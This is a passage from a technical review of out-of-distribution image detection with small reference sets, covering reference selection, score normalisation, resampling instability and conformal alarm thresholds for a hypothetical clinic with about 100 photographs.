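K-Center has to store the outlier, since leaving it out makes the largest distance at least 17. The group on the left then has no reference, so the normal input at 0.5 gets the highest score of the three. Storing the outlier also makes the OOD input at 27 look normal. Herding's references have a mean of 10.5, fairly close to the pool's 9.9, but both come from the same group. k-means++ chooses partly at random, and if its first reference is 12, it has a 47% chance of picking the outlier next.

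Facility location looks best here because the image at 30 is a mistake. If it were a legitimate photograph from a rarely used camera, facility location would give an identical new photograph a score of 18 and flag it, while K-Center would give it 0. AUROC counts each image equally, so a method can do well on a benchmark while handling rare kinds of normal images badly.

### Selection in UFCOD

Li and colleagues compared six selection methods for UFCOD's two-number features. The table gives AUROC averaged over the OOD sets for each ID set.

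| Selection method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.792 | 0.944 | 0.868 |
| Stratified | 0.794 | 0.946 | 0.870 |
| k-means++ | 0.802 | 0.941 | 0.872 |
| Facility location | 0.803 | 0.953 | 0.878 |
| K-Center | 0.807 | 0.804 | 0.806 |
| Herding | 0.797 | 0.932 | 0.865 |

(The paper prints 0.873 as the average for k-means++, but its two results average 0.872.)

Random selection ordered 13.2% of pairs wrongly, compared with 12.2% for facility location. Li and colleagues used five random seeds but don't report the spread of these results, so it is hard to know how much of this small difference is due to chance. They also measured the difference without UFCOD's temperature weighting, and the weighting could make it larger or smaller.

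K-Center's collapse on SVHN is much too large to dismiss in this way. Li and colleagues attribute it to outliers, as in the example above, and conclude that representativeness matters more than diversity. That seems right for SVHN, but they don't explain why K-Center was the best of the six methods on CIFAR-10. Perhaps SVHN's unusual images have energies similar to those of the OOD images, while CIFAR-10's do not. A user without OOD images couldn't check this in advance, which is a good reason to avoid K-Center for this detector.

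The paper also describes facility location inconsistently. Its formula minimises the average distance to the nearest reference, but the text describes minimising the maximum distance, which is what K-Center does. Anyone reimplementing UFCOD from the text could end up with K-Center, the method that failed.

### Choosing 100 images and having 100 images

Facility location can select samples well only if it has enough candidates. The function needs access to the full set of candidates, according to *Facility Location* in the documentation for apricot, a software library that implements it.

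Li and colleagues don't report the size of their pool, and their public code doesn't show it either. In the usage example for *UFCOD*, the user extracts features from a set of training images and then uses facility location to pick 100 of them, so the pool is larger than the reference set. If Li and colleagues used the full training sets, someone had to collect at least 50,000 images for each ID set. Extracting features takes about 0.1 seconds per image, so a pool of 50,000 would need about 83 minutes before selection could begin.

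The random row is the better guide for the clinic, since storing 100 randomly chosen images is the same as having collected only those 100. The small gap between the two rows suggests that UFCOD doesn't depend on having a large pool to select from. But the clinic's photographs may not be a random sample of its future ones. If they all come from one week and one camera, they will cover less of the variation in future photographs than a random sample would, and no selection method can fix this.

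### Exemplars with a general-purpose backbone

Mannix and Bondell (2023), in *A Mixture of Exemplars Approach for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection with Foundation Models*, test selection with DINOv2, the kind of backbone the clinic would probably use. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the DINOv2 embedding of every candidate and scale it to length 1.
2. Use k-means clustering to divide the embeddings into as many clusters as there are references to choose.
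3. Store the image closest to the centre of each cluster, which they call an exemplar.

This resembles facility location, but k-means minimises squared distances and so is more sensitive to outliers. In the example with eight images, k-means would put the outlier in its own cluster and choose 10 and 30, like K-Center. Scaling embeddings to length 1 limits this problem, because two embeddings can then be at most 2 apart.

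Mannix and Bondell's detector, MoLAR, trains a small network on top of DINOv2. They also report results for the frozen embeddings alone, using a training-free nearest-neighbour score with k = 1. Readers can use these results to compare the full training set with a few exemplars, but not to plot a curve between the two.

| ID set | Stored images | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
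| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.958 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 0.939 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 0.899 | 0.922 |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 0.883 | 0.892 |
| ImageNet-200 | 258,951 | 0.863 | 0.931 |
| ImageNet-200 | 600 | 0.871 | 0.964 |

Forty exemplars, four images per class, are enough for a near-OOD AUROC of 0.939 on CIFAR-10, averaged over CIFAR-100 and a second dataset. On CIFAR-100 alone, the AUROC is 0.907, far better than UFCOD's near-chance result on the same pair of datasets.

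With exemplars, almost all of the drop in average far-OOD AUROC for CIFAR-10 comes from SVHN, where AUROC falls from 0.937 to 0.806. On textures it stays at 0.9996. Mannix and Bondell note that DINOv2 does better on OOD datasets that were part of its training data, which included the textures but not SVHN. A clinic's unexpected images may, like SVHN, be absent from that data.

On ImageNet-200, the 600 exemplars outperform the full training set of 258,951 images. This is probably because, with k = 1, a single atypical reference image is enough to make an OOD input look normal, and a larger set is more likely to contain such images. Choosing exemplars near cluster centres excludes most of these atypical images. A larger k might have brought the same benefit without discarding any data, so this result doesn't show that less data is better.

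All these exemplars came from the full training sets. Mannix and Bondell compare selected and random exemplars only for MoLAR, not for the frozen embeddings alone. Selection raised MoLAR's near-OOD AUROC from 0.896 to 0.944 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.943 to 0.955 on CIFAR-100. These gains overstate what the clinic could expect, because MoLAR also uses its exemplars as class centres during training, so a better choice improves the embeddings as well as the reference set. In a semi-supervised version with labels only for the exemplars, selection didn't improve near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 (0.932 without it and 0.931 with it).

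Selection also makes results more consistent. With PAWS, an older semi-supervised method, random exemplars gave a CIFAR-10 classification accuracy of 92.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points over five runs. Selected exemplars gave 94.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. These figures measure classification accuracy, not OOD detection, but an unlucky random draw could plausibly affect both.

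Even good selection can miss whole classes. Mannix and Bondell chose 202 exemplars from Food-101, which has 101 kinds of dish, and covered all 101 in only 25% of runs. Random selection would do much worse, missing 13 or 14 classes on average if all were equally common. Mannix and Bondell warn that small classes are the most likely to be missed, and recommend choosing a fixed number per class when labels are available.

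### Clipping extreme values instead of dropping images

A detector can also keep every reference and reduce the influence of the extreme ones. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this one embedding coordinate at a time. For coordinate j, the method computes the mean μⱼ of the stored values and a distance dⱼ from the mean that covers a chosen percentage of them. It then moves any stored value outside [μⱼ − dⱼ, μⱼ + dⱼ] to the nearest end of that interval. It leaves new inputs unchanged.

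In the example with eight images, the mean is 9.875. If d is also 9.875, only the outlier lies outside the range, and clipping moves it from 30 to 19.75. The nearest-neighbour score of an OOD input at 27 then rises from 3 to 7.25, as intended. But the score of an OOD input at 19 falls from 6 to 0.75, because the clipped outlier is now its nearest reference. Clipping can therefore create references where there was no ID data.

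In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the benefits of clipping outweighed this drawback. With ImageNet as the ID set and iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) as the OOD set, clipping lowered the FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour score from 30.4% to about 24.8%. Liu and colleagues count iNaturalist as near-OOD, but Mannix and Bondell count it as far-OOD. Clipping also improved NNGuide, a score that combines nearest neighbours with the classifier's confidence. Its average FPR95 over five OOD sets fell from 27.9% to 25.3% on ImageNet, and from 9.6% to 8.7% on CIFAR-10.

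These experiments used the full training set as references and a backbone trained on it, so they don't show whether clipping helps with 100 images. Users also have to choose how much to clip. If the range covers 95% of the values in each coordinate, clipping changes about 38 of the 768 coordinates in an average photograph's embedding, so the method alters ordinary images as well as outliers.

With 100 photographs, someone at the clinic could look at the few that are farthest from the rest. Unlike clipping or any of the selection methods, a person can tell an overexposed photograph from a normal one taken with a rare camera.

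### How far a score moves by chance

The clinic cannot choose its references from a large pool, so it needs to know how much its results depend on which references it happens to have. Lee and Kang measure this by resampling a detector's reference set with replacement, keeping the set the same size, and recomputing the score of a fixed input. After 200 repetitions, the standard deviation of the scores, which they call verdict instability, shows how sensitive that input's score is to the choice of references.

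Their formula for it, σ/√n, which the previous section used, follows from a short calculation. Suppose a detector scores an input by its distance r from the mean of the nearest class, and let u be the unit vector from the mean to the input.

1. A new draw of n references shifts the class mean by a small random vector e. If C is the covariance of the class, the covariance of e is C/n.
2. The input's new distance from the mean is ‖r·u − e‖, which is the square root of r² − 2r(u·e) + ‖e‖².
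3. When e is small compared with r, this is approximately r − u·e. A shift directly towards or away from the input changes the distance by its full length, while a sideways shift hardly changes it.
4. The variance of u·e is uᵀCu/n. Writing σ² for uᵀCu, the variance of the class along the direction of the input, gives a standard deviation of σ/√n.

Direction matters in the four-point example from the first section because the variance is 16 horizontally and 1 vertically. With n = 4, the standard deviation of the score is 4/√4 = 2 for an input directly to the right of the mean and 1/√4 = 0.5 for an input directly above it.

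Lee and Kang's full detector has a second term that penalises inputs unusually close to the overall mean. This would help with inputs like (0, 0) in the four-point example. The term also adds a second source of noise to their formula, but usually a small one, because the overall mean is computed from all the references.

### Testing the formula

The formula closely matched Lee and Kang's resampling results, although they did not fit any part of it to them. It accounted for between 82% (CIFAR-100) and 97% (DermaMNIST, a set of skin lesion images) of the variation in instability between inputs (R²). The typical ratio of measured to predicted instability was between 0.95 and 1.01.

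Most of the remaining error comes from inputs that lie between two classes, where resampling can change which class mean is nearest. On CIFAR-100, the nearest mean changed in 8% of resamples, and accounting for this raised R² from 0.82 to 0.92. The clinic would not have this problem because it has only one class.

DermaMNIST is the best natural test of the effect of n because its seven classes have between 80 and 4,693 references. If the smallest and largest classes were equally spread out, scores for the smallest should be about 7.7 times as unstable. The formula had an R² of 0.92 with the true counts, but 0.28 when Lee and Kang replaced every count with the average.

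Rare lesions may also look different from common ones, so this test alone can't rule out that something other than the count is responsible. Lee and Kang therefore assigned counts to ImageNet classes at random and found a similar effect. They also measured the same classes at two different sizes:

| References per class | Predicted increase in instability | Measured increase (median) |
|---|---|---|
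| 400 reduced to 100 | 2.00 times | 1.96 times |
| 400 reduced to 50 | 2.83 times | 2.73 times |
| 500 reduced to 25 | 4.47 times | 4.20 times |

Most of Lee and Kang's reference sets held 400 images per class, but they also tested much smaller ones. When they held the nearest class fixed, the formula was accurate to within 1% above about 30 references per class. The error grew to about 3% for 15 to 29 references and 8% for 5 to 14. So estimates for a reference set of 100 are within the tested range, and those for 25 are just below the range in which Lee and Kang consider the formula reliable.

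The formula only covers detectors based on a class mean. Lee and Kang didn't resample the references for nearest-neighbour scores, which respond differently. With k = 1, a score doesn't change unless the draw adds a closer reference or removes the nearest one. Resampling 100 references with replacement leaves out the nearest one 37% of the time, and the score then jumps to the distance of the closest one drawn. The clinic could measure this on its own embeddings, and 200 resamples would take little time because it has already computed them.

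### When chance changes the verdict

A score that moves slightly only matters if it crosses the threshold. If its random variation is roughly bell-shaped, the probability that a new draw reverses the verdict is

Φ( −m√n / σ )

where m is the distance between the score and the threshold, and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses σ = 1.

| References | Standard deviation of the score | Flip probability, 0.1 from the threshold | Flip probability, 0.5 from the threshold |
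|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 16% | Less than 0.1% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 2% | Less than 0.1% |

An input 0.1 from the threshold needs about 270 references to bring its flip probability down to 5%. For an input 0.5 from the threshold, the formula gives 11, but it is unreliable for so few references. A hundred references are therefore enough for most inputs far from the threshold, while decisions on inputs near it still depend partly on chance.

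The flips are correlated across inputs because all inputs share the same shifted mean. Inputs that lie in the same direction have their scores shifted together. If an unlucky draw pushes the mean away from photographs with a bright background, the clinic's detector will score all of them too high until someone changes the reference set. AUROC can look stable even when this happens, because it averages over many directions. The table also treats the threshold as fixed, although the clinic has to estimate it from a small sample too.

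### Why a high score is a poor sign of an unstable verdict

Lee and Kang tested 11 common OOD scores on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For nine of them, including the nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores, inputs with higher scores tended to have verdicts that depended less on which samples were drawn. The other two scores measure how spread out the data are around the input, rather than how far the input is from the data. With the nine scores, sending the highest-scoring inputs to a person for review would therefore tend to miss the verdicts that depend most on the draw.

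The explanation lies in σ, which depends on direction. If pᵢ is the share of an input's squared offset that lies in direction i, and vᵢ is the class's variance in that direction, then

σ² = ∑ᵢ pᵢvᵢ

Suppose a class has a variance of 10 in each of 10 directions and 0.1 in each of another 90. Let σ be the class's standard deviation along an input's offset from the mean. For ID inputs, the 10 high-variance directions account for about 92% of the squared offset, so σ is about 3.0. For an OOD input whose offset is spread evenly over all 100 directions, σ is about 1.0. With 100 references, the ID input's score has a standard deviation of 0.30, while the OOD input's score has a standard deviation of only 0.10, however far the input is from the mean.

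Lee and Kang then simulated the review process by removing up to half of the inputs, highest scores first, and measuring the average instability of the rest. The table compares this with removing inputs at random, so a positive number means the score did worse than chance.

| Score used to choose inputs for review | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | DermaMNIST (3 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of neighbour distances | −7.0% | −8.8% | −19.7% |
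| Local dimension | −5.6% | −6.8% | −19.7% |
| Energy | +2.0% | +3.0% | −14.3% |
| Highest class probability | +2.3% | +1.9% | −6.8% |
| Mahalanobis | +3.9% | +3.2% | +13.1% |

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the harm is only a few percent. The two classifier-based scores, energy and highest class probability, become useful on DermaMNIST, where class sizes differ greatly. Lee and Kang's explanation is that a classifier's output partly reflects how common each class is, and therefore how many references it has.

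These scores can still be used for detection. A chest X-ray far from every fundus photograph should get a high score, and it is good that this verdict is stable. But a stable verdict may be wrong, because a detector can miss the same disease with every possible reference set.

The flip probability is more useful than the score alone for deciding which verdicts to review because it accounts for the distance from the threshold. The clinic could calculate it for a detector based on the mean of its 100 embeddings. The calculation needs uᵀCu but not the inverse of C, so it avoids the main difficulty of the Mahalanobis score with few samples. In Lee and Kang's tests, the calculation still worked for a class with 80 references and 768 embedding dimensions.

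## Normalising scores and setting the alarm threshold

Whether a verdict flips depends on how far the score is from the threshold, which the clinic still has to choose. AUROC doesn't help with that choice, because it only measures how well the scores rank inputs. A detector with a high AUROC can also miss many OOD images. Suppose ID and OOD scores are bell-shaped with equal spread, and AUROC is 0.937, UFCOD's average. A threshold that flags 5% of ID images then catches about 70% of OOD images, and one that flags 1% catches only 44%.

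Those figures assume that the threshold is in exactly the right place. Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, show how far off it can be. They built defect detectors from frozen DINOv2 embeddings and four normal images per product, and set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 20%. On MVTec, a benchmark with 15 kinds of product and material, adding noise to the test images raised the false-alarm rate from 21% to 34%, while the share of defects caught stayed at 87 to 88%.

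### Dividing embeddings by their length

Some of the difficulty arises before scoring. An embedding has a direction and a length, and differences in length can distort distances. If two embeddings have lengths a and b, with an angle θ between them, their squared distance is

(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − cos θ)

If a reference embedding has length 10, an ID input of length 10 at an angle of 60° to it is at distance 10. An OOD input of length 5 at 70° is at distance 9.5, so it looks more normal even though its direction differs more. Dividing every embedding by its own length first changes the distances to 1.00 and 1.15, which correctly places the OOD input farther from the reference.

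Sun and colleagues found this pattern on ImageNet, where ID embeddings tended to be longer than OOD ones. They report that dividing each embedding by its length improved the FPR95 of their nearest-neighbour score by 61.05%, but don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative reduction. FPR95 with normalisation was 38.5%, so on either reading it must have been about 99% without normalisation, which is worse than random guessing (95%).

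Embedding length causes a different problem for the Mahalanobis score, which treats the embeddings of a class as Gaussian. In many dimensions, Gaussian embeddings have nearly the same length. For example, with 768 independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1, the average length is about 27.7 and the standard deviation is 0.7. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that real lengths often vary far more than a Gaussian model predicts. With one such backbone, SwinV2-B, short embeddings got low scores whether the image was ID or OOD, so the detector accepted many OOD images as ID.

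Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, is to divide each embedding by its length before computing the means and the covariance. They tested it with ImageNet as the ID set:

| Backbone | OOD data | FPR95, original | FPR95, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 models | Five datasets | 42.5% | 34.9% |
| SwinV2-B | NINCO (near-OOD photographs) | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| ViT-B/16, "augreg" training | Five datasets | 25.7% | 28.3% |

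Normalisation made detection worse for only three of the 44 models. Two of them were vision transformers trained with "augreg", a particular mix of data augmentation and regularisation. Their embedding lengths already roughly matched the Gaussian model's predictions, so there was little to correct.

Normalisation also fixes some embarrassing failures. An image with little variation, such as a completely black photograph taken at the clinic with the lens cap on, often produces a short embedding. With SwinV2-B, the original score failed to flag at least 10% of the images in ten of 17 sets of simple synthetic images. The normalised score did not miss that many in any of the sets.

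Normalisation suits small reference sets because it has no parameters to estimate, but it doesn't make the covariance easier to estimate. Müller and Hein had over a million labelled images for that. The clinic, with far fewer, would still need shrinkage.

### How the number of references shifts UFCOD's scores

UFCOD's soft-minimum score is −T times the logarithm of a sum with one term per reference. A reference at distance d contributes exp(−d/T), which is at most 1. With m references the sum is therefore at most m, and the score can't fall below −T log m. At UFCOD's temperature of 0.5, this gives:

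| References in the sum | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|
| 10 | −1.15 |
| 80 | −2.19 |
| 100 | −2.30 |
| 150 | −2.51 |

Adding references also lowers typical scores. If the clinic stored every reference twice, each sum would double and each score would fall by 0.5 · log 2, or 0.35. Going from 100 references to 400 of the same kind lowers scores by about 0.69. Li and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.78 and 0.84 for the raw scores of ID images, so this shift is nearly one standard deviation. The ranking would hardly change, but a threshold chosen with 100 references would be much too high. Averaging the terms instead of summing them removes the offset.

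The offset also shows that a published average doesn't fit the paper's printed formula. Li and colleagues give an average raw score of −2.45 for SVHN, for which they stored 100 references. The lowest possible score with 100 references is −2.30, when an image's energies exactly match all of them. Their appendix mentions using the ten nearest references, but that would raise the limit to −1.15 and make the CIFAR-10 average of −2.17 impossible too. They may have used a higher temperature or more references for these figures. Either way, anyone who reimplements UFCOD should compute their own averages instead of copying the published ones.

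### What a z-score of 2 means

Li and colleagues put scores from different domains on a common scale by z-scoring them:

z = (s − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reference scores. Subtracting μ and dividing by σ, which is positive, doesn't change the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same. In their ablation, it was 0.8925 both before and after this step.

They argue that z-scoring allows a single threshold for every domain. It does remove the offset, but the same z-score can correspond to very different false-alarm rates, depending on the shape of the score distribution:

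| Distribution of normal scores | Share at z = 2 or above |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 0% |
| Bell-shaped (Gaussian) | 2.3% |
| Exponential (long upper tail) | 5.0% |
| 80% at z = −0.5 and 20% at z = 2 | 20% |

The last row is the worst case. By a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, at most 20% of any distribution's values can be two or more standard deviations above the mean. Soft-minimum scores have a lower limit but no upper one, so there is no good reason to expect a symmetrical bell shape.

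Estimating μ and σ from 100 scores adds error. For Gaussian scores, the estimated threshold μ + 2σ has a standard error of about 0.17σ. The actual false-alarm rate will then be between about 1.5% and 3.4% in two thirds of cases.

The published results show the effect of such errors. After z-scoring, the scores of ID images had a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.86 on CIFAR-10, and −0.12 and 1.06 on SVHN. Even if both distributions were Gaussian, a threshold of 2 would flag 1.3% of ID images on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on SVHN.

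### Why references look too normal

UFCOD computes μ and σ on the reference set itself. With a nearest-neighbour score and k = 1, each reference would be its own nearest neighbour and score 0, so any threshold based on these scores would flag practically every new image.

With the soft minimum, the bias is less obvious, but it is largest for isolated references. Each reference's match with itself adds 1 to the sum. In a crowded region where the other references already contribute 20, this lowers the score only from −1.50 to −1.52. For an isolated reference whose 99 neighbours are all at distance 3, it lowers the score from 0.70 to −0.11. This matters because the clinic uses the scores of isolated references to see how high normal scores can get, which it needs to know to set a threshold.

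Leave-one-out scoring removes this bias by comparing each reference with the other 99. This takes almost no time for a nearest-neighbour detector, because the distances between references are quick to compute. For the Mahalanobis score, the clinic would have to recompute the mean and covariance repeatedly, leaving out one photograph at a time.

A small bias in the other direction remains, because leave-one-out scores use 99 references, while a new image is compared with all 100 and so tends to score slightly lower. In the four-point example from the first section, each reference scores 2 when left out, whereas the two new ID inputs score 1. The difference hardly matters with 100 references, but it can with four. Thai and Nguyen also scored test images against the same three-image subsets as the calibration images, which raised the false-alarm rate on uncorrupted MVTec images from 21% to 26%.

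Leave-one-out scoring can also mislead if the selection method spreads the references out. In the previous section's eight-image example, facility location stored the images at 1 and 12. Leaving either one out gives a score of 11, but the five ordinary images that weren't stored score only 1 or 2. With a selected reference set, calibrating on a random sample of unselected images is better.

### Splitting the samples

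The cleanest remedy is to hold some photographs back for calibration, so that calibration images and new images go through the same procedure. The disadvantage is that this splits the photographs into two smaller sets.

Splitting the data can make a detector miss many more outliers when there is little data. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024) showed this in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, using tables of measurements instead of images. On WBC, a medical dataset with 223 observations, a nearest-neighbour detector caught 7% of the outliers with a split and 60% with leave-one-out scoring. On a satellite dataset with 6,435 observations, the detection rate was 35% with a split and 36 to 37% with methods that reuse the data. The gap on WBC overstates the loss for a clinic that judges each image separately, because Hennhöfer and Preisach tested many observations at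 once, which requires much finer calibration.

For the clinic, leave-one-out scoring is probably the better choice, because it uses all 100 photographs for both purposes. However, the exact guarantees below apply only to a split, because leave-one-out scores come from overlapping reference sets. Hennhöfer and Preisach describe their leave-one-out results as approximations, although their nearest-neighbour detectors showed no sign of exceeding the intended error rate.

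### A threshold from ranked scores

Conformal prediction turns calibration scores into a threshold without assuming any particular distribution. For a new image x and n calibration images, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use what amounts to

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above S(x)) / (n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm if p(x) is at most the target rate α. The argument for this rule is short:

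1. Suppose x is normal and comes from the same source as the calibration images. Together they make n + 1 scores.
2. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among them, from highest to lowest.
3. The p-value is this rank divided by n + 1. It is therefore at most α with a probability of at most α.

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), when the new score is above every calibration score. The alarm can therefore never go off with fewer than 19 calibration images at a 5% limit, or fewer than 99 at a 1% limit. Thai and Nguyen had four calibration images per product, so their smallest p-value was 0.2. At targets of 1%, 5% and 10%, they recorded no false alarms and caught no defects.

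With 100 calibration images and a 5% target for false alarms, the clinic can flag a new image if its score is among the five highest of the 101, since 5/101 is 4.95% and 6/101 is 5.94%. The threshold is therefore the fifth-highest calibration score, and the average false-alarm rate is 4.95%.

The nonconform package, described in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), also offers p-values that can be arbitrarily small, but for scores above the highest calibration score, these rely on an assumption about the tail of the distribution.

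### How far the actual rate can be from the target

The 4.95% is an average over many hypothetical clinics, each with its own 100 calibration images. If one clinic's set happens to contain unusually low scores, its threshold will be too low for as long as the clinic uses it.

Bates and colleagues give the exact distribution of the actual false-alarm rate. If the threshold is the ℓ-th highest of n calibration scores, and scores are continuous, the rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution. To see why, replace each calibration score by the share of normal images that score higher. These shares are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the detector. The false-alarm rate is the ℓ-th smallest of them. For a 5% target, this gives:

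| Calibration images | Threshold | Average rate | Standard deviation | Chance that the rate is above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Highest score | 5.0% | 4.8 points | 14% |
| 50 | 2nd highest | 3.9% | 2.7 points | 3% |
| 100 | 5th highest | 4.95% | 2.1 points | 2% |
| 400 | 20th highest | 5.0% | 1.1 points | Less than 0.1% |

With 100 images, the actual false-alarm rate will be between 2.0% and 8.9% in nine cases out of ten. Its standard deviation falls roughly with the square root of the number of images, so halving it takes about four times as many. A better backbone doesn't reduce this variation, because the rate has the same distribution for every detector with continuous scores.

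If the clinic wants confidence about its own alarm, it can choose a stricter threshold. Suppose it raises an alarm only above the highest calibration score. The actual rate exceeds a only if all n calibration images miss the top share a of normal scores, which has a probability of (1 − a)ⁿ. For a = 5%, this falls below 5% at n = 59, because 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048. The same calculation gives the other counts in the last column:

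| Limit on false alarms | Images needed to meet it on average | Images needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 14 |
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

With 100 in-distribution images, the clinic can set the threshold at the second-highest score and be 96% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 5%. The false-alarm rate then averages only 2%, so the threshold is higher than a 5% average would require and misses more OOD images.

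The same uncertainty affects published results, because researchers also estimate false-alarm rates from a limited number of ID images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) proposes adding a safety margin to the estimated rates before computing AUROC and FPR95. This makes the corrected figures deliberately conservative, though not necessarily more accurate.

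None of this limits the number of missed OOD images. Even a detector that produced random scores could meet the 5% limit. UFCOD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is 0.547. If the in-distribution and OOD scores are both bell-shaped with equal spread, a threshold that gives exactly 5% false alarms would catch only about 7% of the OOD images.

### Many images at once

A 5% false-alarm rate may be too high for a busy clinic. If the clinic screens 1,000 images, of which 10 are OOD, and catches nine of them, it will also get about 50 false alarms, so only 15% of its alarms will be real.

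The clinic could instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of a batch of N images, finds the largest j for which the j-th smallest p-value is at most jα/N, and flags the j images with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this procedure limits the false discovery rate with conformal p-values, on average over calibration sets.

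With few calibration images, however, the procedure can lose almost all its power. With a batch of 200 images and a limit of 10%, flagging a single image requires a p-value of at most 0.0005, and therefore at least 1,999 calibration images. With 100 calibration images, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so the procedure must flag at least 20 images or none. Hennhöfer and Preisach used this procedure in their experiments, which helps explain why splitting a small dataset hurt their results so much.

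Fisher's method, a common way to combine p-values into one test of whether a whole batch is normal, assumes that the p-values are independent. Conformal p-values from the same calibration set violate this assumption because an unlucky set makes them all too small together. Bates and colleagues show that with a large calibration set and a batch three times its size, a nominal 5% test wrongly rejects 20.5% of normal batches, and they derive a correction.

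### When calibration images differ from new ones

All these guarantees require exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the calibration images and new normal images is the same in any order. Independent random draws from one source satisfy this. A hundred photographs of 50 patients, two each, provide less information than photographs of 100 patients. Removing odd but legitimate photographs from the calibration set breaks exchangeability, because the clinic won't be able to remove similar ones from its future images.

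Undetected OOD images in the calibration set tend to have the opposite effect, making the alarm go off too rarely, according to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025). Suppose three of the clinic's 100 "normal" photographs show a disease and get the three highest scores. The fifth-highest score overall is then the second-highest among the 97 normal photographs. The average false-alarm rate falls to 2%, and the detector misses more disease. If hidden OOD images score lower than normal ones, they can raise the false-alarm rate instead.

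Drift, a change in the normal data after calibration, can raise the false-alarm rate much more. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained classifiers on simulated radar images with heavy added noise and set a nearest-neighbour threshold for 1% false alarms. The threshold flagged 1.0 to 1.7% of new images with the same noise, but 45 to 94% of simulated images without it, even though the classifiers still recognised the objects in the noise-free images well.

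Much smaller changes can matter too. In Thai and Nguyen's tests on MVTec, noise raised the score of a typical normal image by only about 4%. The effect also depended on the kind of change and on the data. With four calibration images and a 20% target, the false-alarm rate on MVTec was 34% under JPEG compression and 22% under blurring. On VisA, another set of product images, the rate stayed between 13% and 15% under all four changes tested.

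Adding calibration images doesn't keep the false-alarm rate at its expected level if they were all taken before imaging conditions changed. Going from four images to eight lowered the false-alarm rate on noisy MVTec images from 34% to 28%. But the expected rate fell from 20% to 11%, because eight images allow a stricter threshold, so the actual rate went from 1.7 times the expected rate to 2.5 times. If the clinic buys a new camera, it should take new calibration photographs with it. It needs at least 19 to keep the false-alarm rate to 5% on average, or 59 to be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%.

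A clinic could instead try to use a threshold set at other clinics. The counts in the table then refer to clinics, not photographs, because a thousand images from one clinic provide little information about how much clinics differ. Thai and Nguyen prove this for product categories. Without further assumptions, certifying a threshold for a new category with 95% confidence takes at least 14 categories for a 20% limit on false alarms and 59 for a 5% limit, even if the threshold causes no false alarms in any category tested. Their method left only three or four categories for this final check, and none of its 960 configurations produced a usable threshold.

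## What can stand in for more samples: better backbones, class names and light training

A better backbone can raise AUROC without more images, but it doesn't reduce the number of calibration images a clinic needs for a given false-alarm rate. Class names and a little training can also raise AUROC, though mostly when the ID data have several labelled classes, and the clinic has only one.

### Larger frozen backbones

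Barkley and colleagues kept the score fixed and changed the network that produces the embeddings. They computed the label-free Mahalanobis score on frozen embeddings from DINOv3, a family of general-purpose vision models. SSB-hard and NINCO are two near-OOD sets for ImageNet, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| ID set | OOD set | AUROC, small model | AUROC, base model | AUROC, large model |
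|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200 | NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the share of wrongly ordered pairs falls from 13.6% with the small model to 3.0% with the large one. The diffusion-based detectors with a CelebA backbone stayed near 0.6 on these datasets, no matter how many references they used.

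AUROC on SVHN drops slightly as models get larger, so a bigger backbone isn't better on every dataset. A newer one isn't always better either. Among base-size models, DINOv2 beats DINOv3 on CIFAR-100 (0.952 against 0.923) but does much worse on SVHN (0.829 against 0.990). A backbone chosen for its results on one kind of OOD data could be a bad choice for another.

These results don't show how many samples a better backbone saves, because Barkley and colleagues never varied the number. They fitted every detector on the standard training set, which has 50,000 images for CIFAR-10 and about 259,000 for ImageNet-200. A larger backbone could make the covariance harder to estimate. The small DINOv3 model produces 384 numbers per image and the large one 1,024, so the covariance grows from about 74,000 separate entries to 525,000. With the large model and 100 photographs, the clinic would have no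 data on the spread in 925 of the 1,024 directions. The study's λ of 0.0001 might be far too small for those directions, so the clinic would do better to choose the amount of shrinkage from its own data.

The closest evidence for a strong backbone with few reference images is still from Mannix and Bondell, who reached an AUROC of 0.907 on the same CIFAR pair with 40 images selected from the full training set.

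### Whether the choice of score still matters

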